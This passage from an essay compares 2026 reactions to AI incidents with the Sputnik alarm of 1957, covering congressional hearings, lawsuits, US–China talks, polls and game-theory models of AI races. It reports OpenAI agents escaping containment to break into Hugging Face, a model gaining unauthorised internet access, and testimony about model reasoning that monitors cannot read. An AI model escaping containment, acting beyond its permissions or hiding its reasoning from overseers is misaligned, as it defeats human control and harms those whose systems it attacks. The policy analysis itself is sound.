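| September | Heads of AI companies call for slowing down | Came afterwards; a senator cited warnings about AI alongside the break-in |
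| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | Direct |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | A different incident |
| 24–26 September | The United States and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Came afterwards; they had agreed to hold talks in May |
| 29 September | Six technology company leaders sign a voluntary accord | Came afterwards; it addressed general concerns about AI |
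| 29 September | An advocacy group sues OpenAI | Direct |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | Direct |
| 16 October | Politico publishes a draft AI bill by Anthropic | Came afterwards |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Direct |

The steps with a direct connection are all inquiries or lawsuits. None of them gave anyone money to build AI faster.

### OpenAI's two pauses

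On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. The pause was probably connected to the break-in, since OpenAI was still investigating the break-in that month and Wijk and colleagues mention earlier incidents during training.

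The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, had a different cause. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires one review before staff can use a model outside research and another before release.

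These were real setbacks for a company in a commercial race, but OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers believed better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

### Congress and the courts

By 22 July, news of the break-in had brought renewed calls for regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). The next day, Revell reported that the White House was following the incident (2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Congress responded later, when Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes him as citing "new,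 disturbing evidence," probably meaning the reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators had published two weeks earlier.

Hawley called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" and supported his inquiry by citing recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported that by 11 September senators from both parties were demanding information. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, urged the government to look beyond one company for systemic failures, with a view to regulation.

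Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the break-in as the hearing's central example. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley asked why AI developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that negligence and consumer protection laws might already apply, but that relying on them would produce years of confusing cases. He suggested strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, which would make a company pay even if it was not careless. He added that criminal laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous program.

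The best-documented bill of the autumn was a confidential draft that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October, according to The Next Web. The draft would not have required evaluators of AI models to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, which Anthropic blamed on imprecise wording that it said it would rewrite.

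The lawsuits over the break-in relied on existing law. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It sought no damages, only an order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state's lawsuit is the strongest government action against OpenAI over the break-in.

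### Calls to slow down and Trump's refusal

In September the heads of several AI companies called for slowing down, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did so in an essay. Anthropic had argued in April that the United States needed a decisive lead in AI. These positions are compatible, since a country that is well ahead can more easily stop and check its work.

President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from America's lead over China and refused to put on "brakes." On 24 September, before he met Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is." The Business Times, in *‘Under human control’* (2026), took this to mean that he still opposed new safeguards. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control." The newspaper described these as the two leaders' first joint comments on warnings that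 AI could threaten humanity, but did not present them as a response to the break-in.

Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump and his allies were almost alone in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government rules. Trump did respond to the pressure on 29 September, when he secured a voluntary accord, which required no law, with the leaders of six major American technology companies. The accord was meant to address concerns about AI technology, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Because it is voluntary, it depends on the companies continuing to find it worthwhile.

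### The channel to Beijing

The agreement with China predates the break-in. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. China was keener at first. When CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared, the Chinese government had announced the dialogue and the United States had not.

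China's commerce ministry says the first session took place during trade talks in September, before Xi's visit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel at meetings the weekend before the summit. The break-in may have made such a channel seem more urgent, since it was the kind of event one government might want to explain to another, but neither government's announcement mentions the break-in.

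*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the U.S. and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical and promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another session by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it.

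The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit but cited experts who thought working groups could keep problems from escalating. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. An official who cares only about winning the race could support the dialogue for that reason.

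On 10 November Bessent predicted that at their next meeting the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

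Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. The main result made public was an understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports his account, mentions no exchange of testing methods. The understanding limits both countries if they keep it. It would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI's agents attacked without any human deciding that they should, but were not taking part in a military operation.

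At the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new limits among the strains on U.S.-China relations. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

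### What Americans told pollsters

Eisenhower had tried to calm a public that was already mostly calm, while Trump was defending fast AI development against majority opinion. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

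The second figure combines the very worried with the somewhat worried, and a person can be somewhat worried about a danger while thinking it unlikely. But Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one, so the general result does not depend on one pollster's wording.

Neither number shows how much the break-in changed people's minds, because each comes from a single poll after the event. The AP-NORC figure measures what people think of the pace, not what they would give up to slow it. Like the majority for the trade act in the 1950s, the 64 percent might shrink if the question mentioned a drawback, such as that slowing down could let China take the lead.

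### The lead and the brakes

That possibility was the main argument against restraint at the September hearing. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, who wanted to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was less certain but also worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. If they are right, an American pause would let a Chinese company build dangerous AI first, and the American government would have less say over how it was built.

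Bessent also argues that an American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks. This is partly right, because defenders with a better model than their attackers can repair flaws first, which was the idea behind Project Glasswing. But the lead did not prevent the July break-in, because the attacking agents were American. A company that moves faster to stay ahead of China may also have less time to find out what its own agents are doing.

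Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told the senators that AI's capabilities were improving faster than the tools to monitor and control it. Supervisors often check a model by reading its reasoning, but he said that as early as the previous year, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in a form that people could not fully understand. He had no reliable solution, and he thought AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described companies putting AI in charge of building its successors, with less and less human supervision. Hobbhahn warned that "next time, we may not be so lucky," and both thought that waiting for a worse incident would mean trying to regain control when it was hardest to do so.

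Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. Xi's remarks about human control fit this view, though he also has an obvious interest in slowing a rival that is ahead. Gallego's argument is stronger for AI products that the public uses than for companies' internal work. The July break-in began in an internal test, and censoring the internet would do little to prevent a similar one in a Chinese laboratory.

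Much of the disagreement depends on how long "slowing down" would last. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and better monitoring, both of which Ernst could support as safeguards. OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, and the first covered only some of its training. If the American lead is about six months, a few pauses of that length would use up some of it but probably not all. A halt of a year or more could use up the whole lead unless China stopped too, and each government would want a way to check that the other had. An incident channel cannot provide that check, because each side decides what to report.

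## Which features of the 1957 reaction recurred

Sputnik led to two new American agencies within a year. By early December 2026 there was no record of a new American agency created in response to Mythos or the OpenAI break-in, but other parts of the 1957 reaction had recurred.

| Feature | Sputnik, 1957 | Go matches, 2016–17 | Mythos, 2026 | Break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible surprise | Yes | Yes, on live broadcasts | Partly: the public could not use the model | Yes, through news reports |
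| People read it as a rival's lead | Yes | Yes, including some Chinese government advisers | Only in China | No |
| Reassuring facts stayed secret | Yes, the U-2 photographs | None known | None known | None known |
| Issue-makers and interested parties raised the alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposals were ready | Yes | Yes | Partly: officials adapted an export law | Partly: existing liability law, but no agreed bill |
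| New agencies or budgets outlasted the alarm | Yes | Yes, though planning had begun earlier | None so far | None so far |
| The reaction spurred the rival | Yes | Yes, China's plan alarmed Americans | Not documented | Not documented |

In all four cases, people with something to gain helped raise the alarm. Their involvement is weak evidence that an alarm is false, because the Air Force was badly wrong about Soviet missiles while Anthropic was at least half right about Mythos.

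The 1957 case is the only one in which the government is known to have had secret intelligence that reassured it. But the American public did not learn of the U-2 flights that supplied it until 1960, so the AI cases may also involve secrets that are not yet public.

### Events and the proposals waiting for them

*From Sputnik to the Moon* (Wolfensberger, 2007) explains the American reaction using political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy change. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. A new policy becomes possible when someone connects all three during a short opening, often called a policy window. A focusing event can open the window, but it rarely changes policy unless somebody has a proposal ready.

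The National Defense Education Act fits this pattern well, since the launch of a satellite did not in itself call for student loans. McClure sent his memo on the day Sputnik first orbited the Earth, according to the Senate history page quoted in STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. By then, school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade, as Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) notes.

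Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, revises his earlier view that a focusing event makes the causes of a problem clearer. He now thinks that a large event becomes a symbol and people give it whatever meaning suits their policies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, long before the official commission on the attacks reported. Many of the act's provisions came from a wish list that the political right had kept for years. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the industry argued that its backup systems had worked.

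Sputnik was just as open to interpretation. Brent Maddin, a doctoral student quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *How Sputnik changed U.S. education*, called it a focusing event for the problem of education. The Air Force thought it showed that the country needed more missiles.

Kingdon's theory also helps explain why Congress acted in 1958 without much public pressure. Wolfensberger cites a Gallup poll from that March in which 40 percent of Americans named the economy as the country's most important problem and 7 percent named Sputniks or other space problems. Congress passed the space and education acts within six months. It also created permanent space committees in both houses, which gave some members a lasting interest in NASA.

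In October 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, yet Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The two polls asked different questions, but a lack of public concern is a poor explanation for the difference from 1958. There was more political agreement then, because the president and the Democratic leaders had agreed to create a space agency and argued mainly about who would control it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found only loose proposals in Congress, including one to ban superintelligent AI.

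Birkland admits that nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects appear, and he has looked for those effects in the two years after an event. By that standard, it is too early to say that the 2026 events produced no lasting institutions.

He also limits the term to events that the main participants in a policy debate could not plan for their own advantage. Mythos fits this condition poorly, since Anthropic chose when to announce the model and had Project Glasswing ready as a response. The break-in is closer to Sputnik, because nobody in the American debate had planned either one.

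### Threats and risks

Securitization theory is more useful for explaining which measures seem justified once people are alarmed. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 statements on AI by American government bodies, technical experts and news organizations. They distinguished threat-based language, in which a speaker names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional measures, from risk-based language, in which a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, often through ordinary regulation.

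Two U.S. government documents on AI differ in how much they emphasize militarization and regulation. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI mentions China 696 times. Of the labels that researchers attached to its text, 10.7 percent were for militarization and 3.3 percent for regulation. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounted for 1.6 percent of the labels and regulation for 20.3 percent.

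The study cannot explain this difference, because the documents came from different kinds of institutions under different presidents. It also counts words and does not follow what governments did afterward. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue, plausibly, that risk-based language makes international agreements easier, but their data don't test this.

The languages of threat and risk were both common in 1957. Russell described a threat when he claimed that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon." Eisenhower came closer to the language of risk when he wrote in a letter that the country faced "not a temporary emergency" but a long-term responsibility. Calling student loans a defense measure helped them pass the House, but Congress passed the main measures of 1958 as ordinary laws and budgets, so those measures are a weaker example of securitization than the alarm around them suggests.

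The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic are a better example, because Howard Lutnick named foreign enemies to justify stretching an old legal power. They also show that threat-based language can slow a country's own developers as well as speed them up.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish statements about protecting a nation from statements about protecting humanity. Americans were making both in September 2026. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade." ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but thought losing the American edge over China would threaten national security.

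These aims sometimes coincide. A government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft also keeps those models from criminals. Earlier research cited by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggests that when the aims conflict, great powers usually put their own position first.

### How race claims sustain themselves

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, argue that talk of a race helps produce the evidence for it. Governments use the claim that there is a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Liu and Widder compared what American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries said about R1, the model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

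Their clearest example is the H800, a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia designed to sell in China after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, and each side could cite the chip as a reason to press on. American officials treated R1's success as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while the Chinese news agency Xinhua concluded that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate.

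Ordinary users were less interested in who was winning. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, while Americans on Reddit discussed Nvidia's share price.

The missile gap followed a similar course. The mistaken belief that the Soviets had a large missile force helped persuade the United States to build one, which gave Soviet planners a reason to build more.

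Liu and Widder go too far, however, when they deny that the commentary describes a real race. R1 competed with American models, and Korolev hurried his satellite because he feared the Americans. Two countries can really be racing even if exaggerated claims made them start sooner or move faster.

In 1957, the race was mainly used to argue for more spending. It has since been used to argue against safety rules as well, a position that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." Abiri does not think a lead in AI is worth giving up safety rules for, because such leads disappear quickly. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

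This is a strong argument against giving up oversight permanently for a temporary lead, but even a short lead can be useful. Project Glasswing used one to repair software before attackers had similar models. Abiri also thinks the bargain survives partly because companies want freedom from oversight. That explanation became less complete in September 2026, when several companies' leaders asked to slow down and the president still refused.

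### The president and his critics trade places

The demand for speed recurred in 2026, but this time it came from the president, Trump, while his critics urged restraint. In 1957 it had come from critics of Eisenhower, who urged calm. Trump had been less definite at first. In late July he said that his administration was considering controls on AI, but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

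On 12 September Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and called the companies' concerns a hoax.

Eisenhower and Trump both told Americans they had little to fear from the technology in the news, but Eisenhower used this reassurance to defend a measured pace and Trump a fast one. Lyndon Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader in 2026, both led the opposition party in Congress as midterm elections approached, though Johnson wanted to speed up while Jeffries wanted to slow down.

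The interested parties had also changed. Convair and the Air Force warned about Soviet missiles and wanted to build more American ones, while Amodei and Altman warned about the kind of product their own companies sold. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called this "regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to win rules that would hold back newer competitors.

Trump, however, said that strong regulation would drive the companies into bankruptcy. If he was right, they would be unlikely to ask for it to protect their profits. Sacks argued more convincingly that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A company with that fear could want its competitors to slow down too, so that it would not lose customers by being cautious, and it could also be right about the danger.

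### Two uses of Sputnik

People who write about AI risk draw two opposite lessons from Sputnik. Some treat it as a warning shot that worked, and think a frightening AI event might likewise prompt action on safety. Sputnik made American institutions act when earlier news of Soviet hydrogen bombs and an ICBM test had not. Others take it as a warning against alarm, because a country that believes it is behind may rush to build something dangerous.

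Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl make the second argument in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They note that in 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. They also cite the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. Germany decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists' decision was reasonable given what they knew, but that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project.

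They are wary of claims about an "AI gap" with China for another reason. Missy Cummings, an AI expert they cite, argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI, which might lead others to spend heavily on copying abilities that do not exist.

Parts of their argument are weaker. They say the missile sprint brought ICBMs sooner, but Sputnik affected how many missiles were built much more than when the first ones were ready. They could also cite a comfortable American lead in AI when they wrote in 2022, but that lead has since narrowed to perhaps six months.

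Sputnik is a flawed model for AI safety because most of the quick action it prompted helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union, and little of it was preventive. The software repairs that followed the Mythos announcement are a better example of prevention. OpenAI's pause in August is another, if the break-in caused it.

The claim that alarm produces racing fits Sputnik well and the Go matches partly, because China had begun planning before Ke Jie lost, but its plan then alarmed Americans. The claim fits 2026 less well, since there is no record that either event led a government to pay for faster AI development. Fear of losing a race still weakened the June order that year and gave Trump his main reason for refusing to slow down.

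The difference may be due to what people feared, since a foreign success alarmed them in the two earlier cases, while American AI alarmed Americans in 2026. Four cases are too few to establish this, and the two from 2026 share a country and a president. If China announced a model that could hack as well as Mythos, Americans would face a dangerous technology and a rival's success at once, which would be a much better test of whether alarm leads to racing.

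## How a frightening AI event differs from a satellite launch

A Chinese leap in AI would resemble Sputnik fairly closely. But a frightening AI event can also be a leap or an accident at an American company, or a crime committed with AI, and none of these would necessarily show Americans that they were behind.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private developers. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI also teaches us something. She included only works that draw lessons from the comparison, so her sample favors people who already find it helpful. Her point is still sound, and it applies to Sputnik too, because each way a frightening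 AI event differs from a satellite launch changes somebody's reasons for racing.

### A rival's success or one's own failure

After Sputnik's launch in 1957, the Soviet Union was the obvious country for Americans to catch up with. An accident at an American AI company doesn't put a rival ahead, so Americans are more likely to blame the company and demand inquiries and damages than to call for a faster program. They responded this way when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An accident at home is therefore less likely than a rival's success to start a race.

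A frightening AI event also gives rivals a reason to help each other. The United States had nothing to gain in 1957 from more reliable Soviet rockets. But no country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues. The paper recommends that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, as the United States did during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. However, one study in Hatz's review found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

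### When the remedy adds to the danger

Americans who wanted to catch up in 1957 asked for bigger rockets and more missiles. A failed launch mostly hurt the country that attempted it. When Korolev skipped the quality checks on Sputnik 2, he risked the rocket and the dog aboard. The missiles increased the danger of nuclear war, which threatened everyone, but nobody feared that a hastily built missile would pursue its own goals.

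Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new, and rushing makes it worse by leaving less time and money for safety research. This is a good reason not to respond to an AI accident by building faster, but each competitor may do so anyway for fear that the others will.

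Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out this problem in a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe their situation:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- **Safety (s)** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete ones. Each team chooses its own level.
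- **Enmity (e)** runs from 0, when a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster.

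Suppose two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 know each other's strength, and enmity is 1. The weaker team gets nothing from coming second, so it will drop every precaution if that would let it win, which would give it a score of 1.1. To stay ahead, the stronger team cannot let its score fall below 1.1, which limits its safety to 0.4. It wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the weaker team would rather let a careful rival win than win recklessly. The stronger team can then raise its safety to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 percent. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

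When two teams know nobody's capability, even their own, each weighs the better chance of winning from a small cut in safety against the added danger. A cut of size x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won half the time anyway, so the cut also adds x/2 to the danger it faces. The gain and the added danger balance at s = µ/(2e), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

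| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Knowing the rival's capability as well as their own usually adds to the danger, because a leader that sees a competitor close behind must cut its precautions. In the last row, however, where enmity and µ are both low, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own. More competitors also add danger in most cases. With enmity of 1 and µ of 2, having five teams raises the risk when teams know nothing from 0 to 60 percent.

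In this model, news of an AI accident matters because it reveals how far apart competitors are. Two competitors cut precautions if they learn that they are nearly level, but the leader can relax if the gap is wide. U-2 photographs reassured Eisenhower in this way.

### What critics of the model reject

The assumption that the highest score always wins is too strong for Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Research involves luck, so they give the weaker side a chance. If k is a side's score, its probability of winning is

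exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A side that leads by 0.4 wins 60 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent of the time when m is 10. In their version, it is safer for both sides' capabilities to be public than for each side to know only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Secrecy about rivals is therefore a poor general rule.

The original model also treats a disaster as no worse than total defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let it be far worse. They consider two countries that can either race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause. Take equal countries, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then give three ranges for the cost of a catastrophe, measured against the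 value of a safe win:

- Below about 1.6 times that value, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls the middle range a trust dilemma. An accident that made losing control look worse could move two countries into that range, where a pause is possible but each needs to trust the other. In the model, the country that is behind is also harder to persuade than the leader. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and the 15 percent figure comes from surveys of researchers' opinions. The thresholds are useful for seeing how the incentives change, but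 not as estimates.

People may not calculate this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play a simplified race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose unsafe development about as often with a 90 percent maximum as with a 60 percent one. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

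Falling behind mattered too, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another, and neither test was planned in advance. In the game, a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Even so, the results are a reason not to expect fear alone to slow a race. A rival's accident might speed it up by revealing that the rival had been cutting corners.

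### Private companies and a race in progress

Eisenhower could cap Vanguard's budget and tell the project to keep its own pace, because the government was paying for it. An American president today has much less direct control over AI companies, which compete with one another as well as with China.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this competition among companies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. A way for companies to commit themselves to safety could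 also help, because without one, a company that pauses after an accident gives its competitors a chance to overtake it.

Private ownership also makes restraint easier in one way, because people can sue a company and a government can regulate it. The Pentagon would have been much harder to sue or regulate in 1957. But companies also lobby, and Rendall and colleagues think the technology industry has done much to promote the story of a race with China. They doubt that the two countries are already racing toward superintelligence, because they see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. China does not appear in public to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They argue that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. It has since tightened its limits again. The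 evidence about China is fairly good but not conclusive, because public statements and actions would not reveal a secret program.

In 1957 a frightened Congress had plenty of room to spend more on space, whereas AI is already heavily funded. Investors in Stargate, a private American data center project announced in January 2025, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, according to AI Frontiers, while the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's dollars. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way.

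A frightening event is therefore less likely to produce a new crash program than it was in 1957. Governments that want to race can relax safety rules or speed up permits for data centers instead. But a race in progress is harder to stop. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, points out that extreme uncertainty is normally a reason to wait under investment theory, yet the United States and China are both investing faster while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He explains this as a game in which each fears that the other will move first. This is compatible with the view that China is not racing to superintelligence, because a country can invest heavily in AI for other reasons.

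### What outsiders can check

Amateurs with radios could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," and they consider the tests of its abilities imprecise and often wrong. The causes of an AI accident are also hard to check. For example, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to rely on OpenAI for their data.

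AI Frontiers is more optimistic about monitoring, arguing that a superintelligence project would need so much computing power, electricity and talent that foreign intelligence agencies would notice. This is plausible for finding a project but not for judging its progress. Corona's photographs ended the missile gap because analysts could count missile launchers in them, but a photograph of a data center does not show how capable its AI is. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, which would make even finding a project difficult.

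Inspections are also a problem, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in their essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading countries and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognizable.

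Two other contributors, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners. Brundage has the stronger case, because Kreps's argument depends on competitors being open, which they have good reasons not to be. In the Armstrong model, openness between closely matched rivals can also add to the risk.

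Uncertainty makes racing more likely, as it did during the missile gap, when analysts could not rule out hidden missiles. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if they are wrong. AI also makes cyberattacks harder to trace, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, so a government might mistake an accident or a crime for a foreign attack.

### An accident as proof of power

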